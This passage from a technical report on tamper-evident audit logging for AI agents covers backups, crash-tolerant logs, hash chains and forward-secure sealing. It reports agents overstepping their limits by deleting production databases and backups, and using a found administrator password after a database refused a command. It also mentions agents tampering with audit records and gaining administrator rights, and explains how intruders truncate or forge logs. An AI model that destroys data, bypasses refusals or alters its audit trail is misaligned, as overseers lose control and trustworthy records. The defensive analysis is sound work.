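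PocketOS and Railway describe the backups differently. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the command only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Yet Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The data clearly survived somewhere, but PocketOS could not reach it for about three days. An operator should probably not rely on a copy that only the provider can restore, unless the contract guarantees restoration.

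Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made through its programming interface, which the agent used. Another customer had encountered the same problem on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour grace period to the programming interface after the PocketOS case, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

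A delay of this kind would have saved PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. An audit log is harder to protect this way, because it may go unopened for months and a 48-hour delay can expire over a weekend. The NCSC therefore advises pairing delayed deletion with an alert that reaches the owner even if an attacker controls the owner's systems. It also advises that customer accounts be unable to empty the area that holds the deleted data.

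Suppose the earlier calculation also includes a one-in-10,000 chance, over the same period, of a command that deletes everything. The probability of losing the log is then about 101 in a million with three copies and 100 in a million with the 10-of-14 code, so the choice between them hardly matters. A fourth copy within reach of the same command would hardly help either.

### What separation requires

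Two copies are independent only if no single event can destroy both. At PocketOS the event was a command sent with one token. A copy on another continent would have been no safer if the same token could delete it, so the first requirement is that deleting each copy takes a different credential. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the incident for insurers, recommends keeping backups in a separate account or region, or as snapshots that nobody can change.

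Agents sometimes destroy copies that are within their reach. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, 392 trials with the databases' standard settings ended in permanent loss of protected rows, and in 215 of them the agent had destroyed only a backup table kept beside the original. Most of these 215 losses came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The others came from a request to free up disk space, much like the one in the example entry at the beginning. Agents given that request also destroyed protected rows of the audit log in 53 trials. The models tested were small, and stronger ones may be more careful, but the agent at PocketOS ran on what was then Anthropic's flagship model.

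A separate credential helps only if the agent can't find it. Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave agents accounts with limited rights. In the main runs, the password appeared in an agent's tool output in 106 trials, and in 24 of those the agent used it, mostly after the database had refused a command.

Keeping an agent's work separate from the original data can also protect that data from the agent's mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database. When the software's tests used the production database, current models wiped it in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the production data survived all 15 sessions.

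Different credentials are not enough if one person holds them all, because that person can delete every copy by mistake or lose every password to the same thief. Castro and Liskov therefore say that each machine should have its own administrator and administrator password. They also say that each should run different software and a different operating system, because a bug in shared software can damage all the copies at once. Running different systems is the most expensive kind of separation. Blum and Beyer warn that maintaining the mix can become overwhelming, so a reasonable compromise may be to keep just one copy on different software.

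A fire or a power failure can destroy everything in a building, so it matters how many sites hold the log. Fragments need more sites than copies do. If an operator spreads 14 fragments over three sites, at least one site holds five or more, and losing it leaves too few to rebuild the log. To survive the loss of any one site, the operator needs at least four sites, with no more than four fragments at each. Three full copies, one at each of three sites, would survive the loss of two sites.

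If every copy is encrypted with the same key, deleting that key makes them all unreadable. The NCSC suggests keeping a spare of the master key on paper in a safe.

### Testing restores

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent run infrastructure commands for DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The agent deleted the production database, and the automatic snapshots disappeared with it, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Amazon, the hosting provider, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He had assumed the backups would be there but had never fully tested a restore.

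An automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a query that counts the rows in one table, and keeps the database until the next night's copy is ready. This shows that the backup opens, but a row count could miss altered entries or a backup that is several days old. A test for an audit log should also check the newest entry's number and compare the restored log's fingerprint with one taken before the backup.

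Restoring a log from backup can also lose recent entries or leave an unwanted account in place. Kaya and colleagues tested the minimum backup procedure documented for four database systems, and it recovered all the protected rows that scripted mistakes had destroyed. They made each backup right after loading the data, so the test did not measure how many newer entries a real restore would lose. On two of the systems, MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. An intruder who had created such an account would still have access to the restored log.

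Transfer speed is also worth testing. A USB 3.0 connection carries at most 5 gigabits per second, so transferring a petabyte over one takes at least 18 days. (Blum and Beyer give 56 hours, which would be right for 5 gigabytes per second.) With 100 such connections in parallel, it would take under five hours.

### Settling copies that disagree

When two copies differ, the operator should first stop any automatic synchronization, because it might overwrite the correct copy. If one copy matches the other up to some entry and then ends, it may just not have caught up yet, or someone may have deleted its last entries.

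If copies differ, the operator can use a trusted fingerprint to identify the correct one. Without a fingerprint, the operator can choose the version that most copies share, but should count copies separately only if they have separate histories. If two of three copies came from an already damaged original, the damaged version would be in the majority. The National Research Council recommends checking records often so that operators find errors before they copy them.

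Majority voting is also unreliable when an entry is missing from some copies. If an intruder deletes an entry from two of three logs, majority voting would wrongly keep the entry out. But if the remaining entry carries a valid signature or MAC, and the intruder did not have the key, that one copy is enough to show that the entry existed, and the operator should restore it to the other logs.

The National Research Council says that operators should investigate a failed check as well as repair the damage. The operator should therefore save the rejected copy before replacing it, because its differences from the correct copy may show whether a disk, a program or a person caused the damage.

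## What can be lost before a record reaches storage?

Copies and fragments protect only the entries that have reached storage. Before that, an entry usually waits in the operating system's memory. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) allows 30 seconds for this wait on its test computer. The drive may then hold the entry in its own temporary memory. A power failure during either wait erases the entry. The queue of waiting entries can also overflow, and an intruder who takes over the machine can change entries still in it.

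### Should the action wait for its record?

Synchronous logging delays an action until its entry is safely stored, whereas asynchronous logging lets the action go ahead while the entry is still in a queue.

Waiting for each entry to be stored is slow because every write takes a minimum amount of time, however small the entry. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that sending 512 bytes to a drive connected by USB 3.0 took 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 times as much took only 48 times as long. At 90 microseconds each, a computer can store about 11,000 entries per second, but a busy one can produce hundreds of thousands. Most audit systems therefore send entries in batches, often tens of seconds apart. An intruder needs only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with a waiting batch.

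Those large numbers come from logs of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. A harness that logs tool calls writes far fewer entries. At 90 microseconds each, storing all 17,613 recovered actions of the July attack one by one would have taken 1.6 seconds. Longer entries or a distant log server would add to this, but synchronous logging of tool calls still causes little delay. The delay becomes a problem when the operator also logs the system calls that the tool calls trigger. For example, the command `rm -r /srv/build/cache` is one tool call, but it makes at least one system call for every file it deletes.

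An entry written before the action can't contain the result, so the harness should write one entry with the request and a second with the outcome. If the machine fails in between, the auditor finds a request without an outcome and knows the command may have run. The harness must also wait for confirmation that the entry is on the disk itself, not just in the drive's temporary memory.

### Queues that overflow

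When entries arrive faster than the system can store them, it must either drop some or make programs wait. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) found in *eAudit* that existing audit tools slowed workloads by a factor of two to eight and lost most events under sustained load. Tamper evidence makes the bottleneck worse because the system must also compute a message authentication code (MAC) for each entry.

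*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a tamper-evident logging system for Linux that reduces this bottleneck. Earlier designs used one key for the whole machine and changed it after every entry, so the processor's cores had to take turns. Nitro gives each core its own key and buffer. Each core computes the MACs for its own entries, and the auditor later merges the logs by time and core number.

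The entries then pass through a two-level cache. Every 200 milliseconds, each core's 32-kilobyte buffer empties into a shared 64-megabyte buffer, and every second the shared buffer empties into a program that writes the entries to disk. On the 36-core test machine, the cores could send at most about 5.8 megabytes per second, so the shared buffer could hold 11 seconds of entries at that rate. Nitro's entries are also short, averaging 24 bytes in a simulated mail server, compared with 850 for Auditd, the standard Linux audit tool.

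Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests 30 times each and counted the share of log data that each system dropped:

| Test load | QuickLog2 | eAudit with MACs added | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Script repeating one command | 90.0% | 29.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Archiving a large folder | 96.4% | 40.2% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Listing file names | 98.0% | 48.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
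| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 31% to 98% losses that the paper's summary attributes to other systems are those of QuickLog2 alone, an earlier tamper-evident system built on Auditd. The original eAudit lost no more than 5% but is not tamper-evident. Nitro adds tamper evidence without the heavy losses that previously came with it.

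The paper also reports that the extra processor time needed for logging fell by a factor of 10 to 25 under stress and 2 to 10 with ordinary programs such as a web browser. In the mail server test with 16 threads, the separate keys explained 80% of the differences in running time between versions of the system. The timing of the buffers mattered more for losses, explaining 53% of the differences in how much was lost.

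The loss figures cover only overflow. An entry can spend about 1.2 seconds in Nitro's two memory buffers, and a power cut during that time erases it. Zhao and colleagues argue that an entry is no less secure in memory than on disk, but their reason, that an intruder with full control could change it in either place, applies to tampering and not to power cuts. A variant called Nitro-R loses nothing under load, according to the paper, but deliberately drops repeats of the same event within one second. This could be a mistake for an agent's log, because the log might show one payment when the agent sent two.

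### When a crash hides a deletion

A crash empties the caches, so the newest entries may be missing or only half written. An intruder can delete entries and then crash the machine to make the gap look like an accident, a problem Blass and Noubir described in 2017. If every gap were treated as tampering, ordinary crashes, which are common, would set off what Ahmad and colleagues call false tamper alarms.

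The auditor therefore needs to know how much an ordinary crash can destroy. Avizheh and colleagues call this number the cache size, *cs*, and count it in entries. If the surviving log ends at entry *n*′, the crash may have damaged any of the last *cs* entries and may have kept up to *cs* later ones from reaching the disk. The auditor must treat all of these as expendable, meaning that their absence proves nothing:

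Expendable entries = *n*′ − *cs* + 1 to *n*′ + *cs*

The test computer handled 500 entries per second and could hold them for 30 seconds, so *cs* was about 15,000. If its log ends at entry 100,000, the expendable entries run from 85,001 to 115,000. A crash could have caused the loss of entry 90,000, but not of entry 80,000.

This rule doesn't catch truncation, the removal of entries from the end of a log. If an intruder cuts the log back to entry 40,000, the expendable range moves back too, and nothing in the file shows that entry 100,000 ever existed. The auditor needs evidence of how long the log had been, and that evidence has to survive the crash.

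The logging key can show whether entries are missing from the end of a log. After each entry, many systems compute a new key from the old one, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and then delete the old key. An auditor who has the first key can recompute the whole series and find which entry the stored key belongs to. If it belongs to entry 100,000 but the log ends at entry 40,000, the log has been truncated. But a crash can happen after the machine has deleted the old key and before it has saved the new one, which leaves no key at all. An intruder can therefore delete the key, and its absence could look like the result of a crash.

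Avizheh and colleagues add a second, "slow" key that changes much less often than the first, "fast" key. At each entry *i*, the logger computes *H*(*k*′, *i*), a hash of the current slow key *k*′ and the entry number. If the hash is below a threshold *T*, the logger replaces the slow key and uses the new one for that entry's MAC. Otherwise it uses the fast key. *T* is set so that the slow key changes once every *m* entries on average, at moments an outsider cannot predict.

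An ordinary crash is unlikely to coincide with one of these changes, so a missing slow key points to tampering. If the key is present, the auditor checks whether it fits a log that ends at *n*′. It fits if it was in use at that entry or would have come into use during the next *cs* entries. A later key means that somebody shortened the log.

A large *m* makes it less likely that a crash destroys the slow key, but lets an intruder remove more entries before the key gives the truncation away. If someone removes *cs* + *ℓ* entries and leaves the slow key alone, the paper puts the chance of escaping detection at no more than

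(1 − 1/*m*)^*ℓ* × 1/(⌊*cs*/*m*⌋ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The tests set both *m* and *cs* to about 16,000. With those values, removing 33,000 entries could go unnoticed 18% of the time, and the chance drops below 1% only after about 80,000 entries. That is under three minutes of logging at 500 entries per second, but it is more than four times the whole recovered log of the July attack. An agent's log would need much smaller values. On the attack's busiest day, 30 seconds of logging produced fewer than three entries on average, though the operator should allow for bursts. Adding more slow keys that change at different rates also helps, because a crash is very unlikely to destroy all of them at once.

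The defence needs a small protected memory for the current keys, which the intruder cannot read while the system runs normally. Otherwise, an intruder watching from inside could save an old key and later restore it alongside a shortened log. The memory doesn't have to stay secret after the takeover, because the old keys are gone by then. Logging about a million entries this way took 40 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 2 seconds for plain text. The slower rate is still 26,000 entries per second, far more than a harness needs for tool calls.

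### Separate hardware and protected memory

Another approach is to move entries out of the operating system's reach before an intruder can take it over. Ahmad and colleagues' HardLog sends them to a small separate computer that only adds to its log, unless a remote administrator sends a delete command over an encrypted connection. HardLog logs synchronously when a program starts or permissions change, since intruders usually gain control at such moments. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds, even if they arrive just after the machine has begun to send a full buffer and have to wait for that transfer before their own. The average slowdown across a range of common programs was 6.3%. The device confirms an entry once it is in memory, before writing it to storage, so it needs about a second of backup power to finish writing if the electricity fails.

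Even a 15-millisecond delay before a log entry is protected may be too long. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that a simple attack could overwrite a log buffer in about 5 milliseconds. The paper's system, OmniLog, copies every entry into protected memory before the system call runs and writes it to a protected drive later. It guards both the memory and the drive with a layer of software that has more control over the processor than the operating system does. This layer also intercepts any command to switch the computer off and saves the waiting entries first, but a sudden power cut would still erase them.

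OmniLog slowed common programs by an average of 3.2% on an ARM computer and 3.6% on an x86 computer, compared with about 29% for Auditd. The x86 figure excludes the overhead of the virtual machine in which all the tests ran. OmniLog records every system call, whereas many operators log only a few kinds to save time. When Gandhi and colleagues compared seven common sets of logging rules with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel, even the best set covered only 15% of an attack's system calls on average.

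*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes NoDrop, which uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log. NoDrop logs synchronously and, according to Zhao and colleagues, guarantees that no entry goes missing. In their stress tests, NoDrop's overhead averaged more than ten times Nitro's.

*EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) describes a logger for small devices, which have less power to spare. It runs inside TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors, and collects entries in groups before encrypting and saving each group. It handled about 435 entries per second in groups of 100, and about 540 in groups of 5,000. The paper gives a top speed of 625, but that matches its times for checking entries rather than writing them. The larger groups are only about a quarter faster, but a power cut can destroy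 50 times as many entries. On a device that logs once a minute, 5,000 entries are three and a half days of records. The protected logs took up about five times as much storage as plain ones, and the prototype kept them in the ordinary file system, where an intruder could still delete them.

All these systems protect only entries from before the takeover, because afterwards the intruder controls what the operating system reports.

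### Should an agent stop when its logger fails?

Linux auditing can slow a computer and sometimes freeze it. When a user complained about this, Grubb (2015) replied in *Auditd framework slowdowns (sometimes freezes) the entire system* that it was "by design", because people who rely on auditing would normally rather have access denied than lose track of who is using what. HardLog and OmniLog follow the same principle. If HardLog's storage is nearly full, it blocks any program that tries to do something it would have to log. OmniLog halts the computer until an administrator retrieves the stored entries.

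The case for halting when the logger fails is stronger for agents than for most software. An agent that aims to tamper with the record, as many did in the July attack, would have a reason to make its logger fail if it could keep working afterward. Halting also disrupts an agent's work little, since the agent can usually continue the task an hour later.

But halting can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a customer service agent that stops leaves people without help. Halting also lets anyone who can flood the log shut the service down, and an agent stuck in a loop could do this by accident.

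Most of this damage comes from stopping in the middle of an action or running out of space without warning, and the operator can avoid both. The harness should let the current action finish, then refuse to start any new action that changes data, spends money, uses a credential or sends information out. The agent can keep reading data while the queue has room. HardLog keeps a few megabytes free for the last entries before a halt, and a harness could do the same so that the log shows when and why the agent stopped. If stopping is dangerous, as it might be for an agent that controls machinery, the operator needs a second logger ready to take over and a person or a simpler program that can bring the equipment to a safe state.

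## How can old records be protected after the logging machine is taken over?

An intruder who takes over the logging machine can read and change everything on it, including the log and any keys. The intruder may be a person, or an agent that has gained administrator rights, as OpenAI's agents did on a cluster of servers in July 2026. Older entries can still be protected from unnoticed changes, but only if the machine destroyed the keys that sealed them before the takeover.

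### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The fingerprint of entry *j* is

*Y*_*j* = *H*(*Y*_(*j*−1), entry *j*)

A simplified example shows how the links work. Three entries are shortened to their minutes, 14, 23 and 31. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of (previous fingerprint + entry)², with 0 as the previous fingerprint for the first entry. A forger wants to change the first entry from 14 to 54.

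| Entry | Original minutes | Original fingerprint | Forged minutes | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 196 | 54 | 916 |
| 2 | 23 | 961 | 23 | 721 |
| 3 | 31 | 064 | 31 | 504 |

If the forger changes only the entry, the first check fails, because 54 gives 916, not 196. Replacing 196 with 916 moves the mismatch to entry 2. The forger therefore has to recompute every fingerprint from the change to the end of the log, which takes a computer very little time. The new fingerprints (916, 721, 504) are as consistent as the originals, so only an auditor who had kept the old final value, 064, somewhere else would notice.

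A real hash function is much harder to fool than this toy, but that doesn't stop the forger, who doesn't need to match any old fingerprint. Several recent systems for agents share this limit with halo-record, and their designers acknowledge it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which chains the decisions of a robot's safety gate, warns that an attacker could replace the whole chain with a new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain of decisions about agents' tool calls. Its checker reports the first break and its cause (a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or altered content), but it finds no break if someone with enough rights has rewritten the whole table.

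### Forward integrity

Adding a secret key to the chain protects against forgery by someone who can write to the log's storage but cannot read the key. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) offers this option for the log of a tool that screens agents' plans for editing genomes. But the logging machine needs the key for every new entry, so an intruder who takes over that machine usually gets the key as well.

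The logging machine can protect old records by repeatedly replacing its key and destroying the old one, as in the crash-resistant log in the previous section. A log has forward integrity if someone who takes over the logging machine cannot change earlier entries unnoticed. Hartung, in *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* (2019), credits Bellare and Yee with introducing the term in 1997, although Futoransky and Kargieman had described related protocols two years earlier that received little attention. Bellare and Yee replaced MAC keys in this way, numbered the entries and marked each change of key in the log.

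### The Schneier–Kelsey scheme

Many later systems build on a design from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). It involves a logging machine that an intruder might take over and a trusted machine that is better protected but not always connected. The two share a secret starting key, *A*_0. For each entry *j*, with content *D*_*j* and type *W*_*j*, the logging machine does the following:

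1. It derives an encryption key from the current key and the entry's type, *K*_*j* = *H*("Encryption Key", *W*_*j*, *A*_*j*), and encrypts the content to get *C*_*j*.
2. It extends the hash chain: *Y*_*j* = *H*(*Y*_(*j*−1), *C*_*j*, *W*_*j*).
3. It computes a MAC of the new link: *Z*_*j* = MAC(*A*_*j*, *Y*_*j*).
4. It stores *W*_*j*, *C*_*j*, *Y*_*j* and *Z*_*j* as the log entry.
5. It computes the next key, *A*_(*j*+1) = *H*("Increment Hash", *A*_*j*), and erases *A*_*j* and *K*_*j*.

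The chain covers the encrypted content, so auditors can check the links even if they can't read the entries. The trusted machine can also give an auditor the encryption keys for certain types of entry, such as tool calls but not medical prompts. Those keys don't let the auditor forge anything, because nobody can compute *A*_*j* from *K*_*j*.

Suppose that an intruder takes over just after the machine has written entry 3 and replaced *A*_3 with *A*_4. The intruder can compute *A*_5, *A*_6 and all later keys from *A*_4. To get *A*_3, they would have to find an input that hashes to *A*_4, which is infeasible, and getting *A*_0 to *A*_2 would mean reversing even more hashes. If the intruder alters entry 2, they can recompute *Y*_2 and *Y*_3 but not the matching MACs, *Z*_2 and *Z*_3. The trusted machine hashes *A*_0 repeatedly to get *A*_2 and *A*_3, and finds that *Z*_2 and *Z*_3 are wrong.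 If the intruder gets in after the machine has written entry 3 but before it has replaced the key, they also get *A*_3 and can rewrite that entry.

The scheme also protects the beginning and end of the log. At the start, the logging machine sends *A*_0 to the trusted machine in an encrypted, signed message, and the trusted machine confirms receipt. The trusted machine then has a record that the log was started, so an intruder can't hide the log's existence by deleting the whole file. If no valid confirmation arrives in time, the logging machine records the failure and closes the log. When a log ends normally, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last keys. After that, even someone with full control of the machine can't change the log unnoticed.

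### What the scheme cannot do

Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect entries written after the takeover. They also say their scheme is unnecessary if a fast, reliable and secure channel always connects the two machines, because the logging machine could then send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. That takes hardware that cannot overwrite what it has recorded, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Even detection requires the logging machine to contact the trusted machine eventually.

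The scheme is still useful for AI agents despite the second limit, even though most of them run on machines with a constant network connection. Most networks don't guarantee delivery, as Hartung points out, and an intruder might take over the log server too. It therefore makes sense to use evolving keys on the log server as well, and on the harness's machine for entries that have not yet left it. How often the machine should send entries depends on how often the operator expects takeovers. Schneier and Kelsey say that if the operator expected one every minute, the machine should send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

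The first limit is harder to work around because the auditor may not know when the takeover happened. An intruder can leave the old entries alone and keep logging normally. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful intruder could record a fake break-in hours after the real one. The auditor would then trust several hours of entries that the intruder controlled.

### Truncation

*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) identified two weaknesses in the scheme. The first is truncation, in which an intruder deletes the newest entries. These are often the ones the intruder most wants to remove, since they may show the break-in.

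A hash chain cannot reveal truncation, the deletion of entries from the end of the log, because each fingerprint depends only on the entries up to that point. In the toy chain, deleting entry 3 leaves 196 and 961, which are still correct for entries 1 and 2. The MACs don't reveal the deletion either, because *Z*_2 also covers only the log up to entry 2. An intruder who takes over after entry 3 can therefore delete that entry and leave a shorter log that passes every check.

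Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the trusted machine would detect the deletion. Ma and Tsudik reply that it can do so only if it has the expected entry count. Who is right depends on whether the log should already have been closed. The intruder can't add anything to the shortened log, not even a closing entry, because the next entry would be number 3 and would need the erased key *A*_3. If the log should have been closed by then, the trusted machine will detect that something is wrong. If the log is still open, the logging machine may appear to have had nothing more to record.

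Regular entries that contain only the time, which Hartung calls metronome entries, would make a silence in the log suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes computing power and storage. The objection is reasonable for a small sensor, but a harness that added one short entry a minute would write only 1,440 a day.

Hartung's own solution, like the key check in the previous section, checks the log's length against the machine's current key. The log contains a marker for every key change, and the machine must prove that it holds the key matching the number of markers. If an intruder has cut off some of the markers, the proof requires an older key, which no longer exists. The solution doesn't protect entries made since the last key change, and an intruder could still destroy the newest key and blame its loss on a crash.

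### Delayed detection

The second weakness arises when an auditor checks a log before the trusted machine has received it. In the Schneier–Kelsey scheme, the auditor recomputes the hash chain, which requires no key, and sends the last link and its MAC to the trusted machine. The trusted machine then reports whether the MAC is correct.

Suppose again that the intruder takes over after entry 3, alters entry 2, and recomputes *Y*_2 and *Y*_3. The MACs *Z*_2 and *Z*_3 are now wrong, but the intruder holds *A*_4 and can write an entry 4 with a correct MAC that continues the false chain. The auditor finds a consistent chain, the trusted machine confirms *Z*_4, and the auditor accepts the altered log. Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection, because the trusted machine will find the wrong MACs once it receives the log and checks them all.

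Ma and Tsudik point out, though, that Schneier and Kelsey never mention checking every MAC. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct MAC on one link as a MAC on every earlier entry, and they validate a finished log using only the chain and the last MAC. This works only if the last key was still secret when the machine used it. An intruder who holds *A*_4 could falsify entry 2, continue the log and close it properly, and the last MAC would be correct. The trusted machine should therefore check every MAC. An auditor who doesn't want to wait could send it all the links and MACs. At 64 bytes per entry, these come to about 1.1 megabytes for the 17,613 recovered actions of the July attack.

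Encryption makes the attack harder, though Ma and Tsudik ignore this to simplify their account. The intruder doesn't have *K*_2, so a replacement for entry 2 would normally decrypt to nonsense. But some encryption methods let an intruder who knows the original text change selected parts of it, and many logs aren't encrypted.

### One running fingerprint for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's remedy for truncation is to replace the separate MACs with a single one that the machine updates at every entry. The log starts with a fixed entry, *L*_1, and its MAC, *μ*_1 = MAC(*A*_1, *L*_1). For each later entry *L*_*i*, the machine computes

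*μ*_*i* = *H*(*μ*_(*i*−1), MAC(*A*_*i*, *L*_*i*))

It then moves on to the next key and erases the old key, the old *μ* and the entry's own MAC.

An intruder who takes over after entry 3 finds *μ*_3 and *A*_4. To remove entry 3, they would need *μ*_2, which the machine has overwritten. They can't extract it from *μ*_3, because nobody can reverse the hash, and they can't recompute it without *A*_1 and *A*_2. The intruder can keep the old entries intact or delete the whole log, but can't remove the last few entries without being detected.

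An auditor who receives *A*_1 can check this log without contacting the trusted machine, but could also use *A*_1 to forge a new log. The logging machine therefore keeps a second running MAC, with a different starting key that only the trusted machine holds. A dishonest auditor could still deceive other auditors until the trusted machine checks the log.

Digital signatures remove this problem because an auditor cannot use the public key to forge entries. In a forward-secure aggregate signature, the machine combines each entry's signature into one running signature and changes its private key after every entry, while the public key stays the same. The operator has to choose the maximum number of key changes in advance, but the machine can continue past that limit by using its last private key to certify a new set of public keys.

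### What it costs

Ma and Tsudik timed three such signature schemes on a laptop with a 1.73-gigahertz processor:

| Scheme | Time to sign an entry and change the key | Time to check 10,000 entries | Space for the private key and running signature, in units of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS-FssAgg | 30 milliseconds | 331 seconds | 2 |
| AR-FssAgg | 11.7 milliseconds | 81 seconds | 3 |
| BM-FssAgg | 5.6 milliseconds | 21 seconds | About 160 |

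Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke both of the faster schemes and identified the mistakes in their security proofs. The attacks recover a private key from a series of consecutive signatures, which lets the attacker forge almost any log.

That leaves the slowest of the three, which takes 30 milliseconds to sign each entry. At 33 entries a second, it would be far too slow for a log of system calls but fast enough for tool calls. Signing all the recovered actions of the July attack would have taken about nine minutes, spread over four and a half days, and checking them about ten minutes. Newer designs can make checking faster. *Practical Cryptographic Forensic Tools for Lightweight Internet of Things and Cold Storage* (Nouma and Yavuz, 2023) reports that, for a log of 34 billion entries, its signatures were 50 times faster to check than those of the most compact alternative,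 at the same signature size.

Saving space is a weaker reason to use running signatures for agents. The hash and MAC in the Schneier–Kelsey scheme take up 64 bytes per entry, which matters for a medical implant but hardly for a log of prompts and outputs. With a single running signature, checking one entry means checking the entire log, and one altered entry makes the signature invalid for all of them, a problem discussed in the next section. The machine could also keep each entry's own signature, but in the basic scheme anyone could then combine the signatures of the first few entries into a valid signature for a shortened log. Ma and Tsudik strengthened their schemes to prevent this.

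### Sealed logs in Linux

Most Linux distributions include the logging service journald, which has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. An administrator has to set up the keys to turn it on. By default, journald computes a MAC for the new entries every 15 minutes, moves on to the next key and erases the old one. Entries from the current 15-minute interval are still unprotected. On the busiest day of the July attack, that would have been about 80 actions on average. Using a new key for every entry would have left almost none exposed.

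Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (2025), found three flaws that had been there from the beginning:

- The checking tool made sure that no key had sealed entries from after its 15 minutes, but not that it had sealed none from before. An intruder could rewrite old entries, seal them with the current key and pass the check.
- If nothing happened for 15 minutes, journald wrote no seal. An intruder could therefore cut off the end of the log, and the missing seals would look like a quiet period.
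- The seals didn't cover all of the indexes that journald uses to filter entries. An intruder could change an index so that an administrator who searched for one program's entries would not see some of them.

None of these attacks breaks the MAC or recovers an old key. The first resembles delayed detection, because the intruder uses a key from after the takeover to authenticate entries from before it. Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023. Version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes journald, included fixes for the first two that December. The truncation fix was incomplete. If journald had stopped and restarted during the last complete 15-minute interval before the break-in, an intruder could still remove the entries journald logged after restarting in that interval.

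### Erasing old keys and guarding the first one

All of these schemes fail if an old key survives. An intruder who finds a copy of *A*_1 can compute every later key and rewrite the log from entry 1 onward. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase a key for good, but Dörre and Ottenhues warn that this is hard to guarantee. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, and many solid-state drives write new data to a different place, so even overwriting the file may leave the old key on the drive.

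Snapshots and backups make the problem worse because they preserve what the live system deletes. If a nightly snapshot includes the logging key, an intruder who can read last night's snapshot can forge every entry made since. The operator should therefore keep the key out of all snapshots and backups, for example by holding it only in memory that they don't cover. Old copies of a running fingerprint are also risky. A backup that contains entries 1 and 2 and their fingerprint, *μ*_2, is a complete, valid log, and an intruder could replace the longer log with it. To detect this, the auditor needs a record of the log's length from another source, such as an outside witness.

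The starting key, by contrast, must be kept, because without it nobody can check the MACs, and it must be stored where the intruder can't reach it. When an administrator sets up sealing, journald displays a verification key to write down and store away from the machine. A reply in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, a thread on the systemd developers' mailing list, warns that "all bets are off" if this key does not stay secret. Anyone who has it can compute the keys for every period.

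The machine that stores starting keys for many logs is an attractive target. Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting each starting key, *A*_0, among several machines so that a thief would have to break into some minimum number of them to recover it. They also describe a way to avoid storing *A*_0. The logging machine announces in advance that the log will end at entry *N*. The trusted machine computes the final key, *A*_*N*, and the encryption keys for all the entries, then erases *A*_0. A thief who later broke into the trusted machine could read the log and forge its closing entry, but could not alter the other entries without being detected.

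With signatures, the key the auditor uses to check the log doesn't have to be secret, but it must be the right one. An intruder who could replace it with their own public key could sign a completely new log. Ma and Tsudik therefore have a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for public keys, certify the key before logging begins.

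## Does one damaged entry spoil the proof for the whole log?

One damaged entry spoils the proof for the whole log if the log has only one running fingerprint, as in Ma and Tsudik's design. The fingerprint depends on every entry, so the check can expose truncation. But a single flipped bit anywhere in the log also makes the check fail, without showing where the bit is. If this check failed on the 17,613 recovered actions of the July attack, an auditor would learn only that at least one of them had changed.

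The alternative is to store a separate MAC, or tag, with every entry. A changed entry then fails its own check while the others still pass. But the tags take up space and time, and an intruder can delete the newest entries together with their tags.

### What a tag per entry costs

KennyLoggings, a Linux logging system from *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020), stores a tag with each entry and changes the key for each one. Zhao and colleagues report that it takes 5% more storage and 40% more running time.

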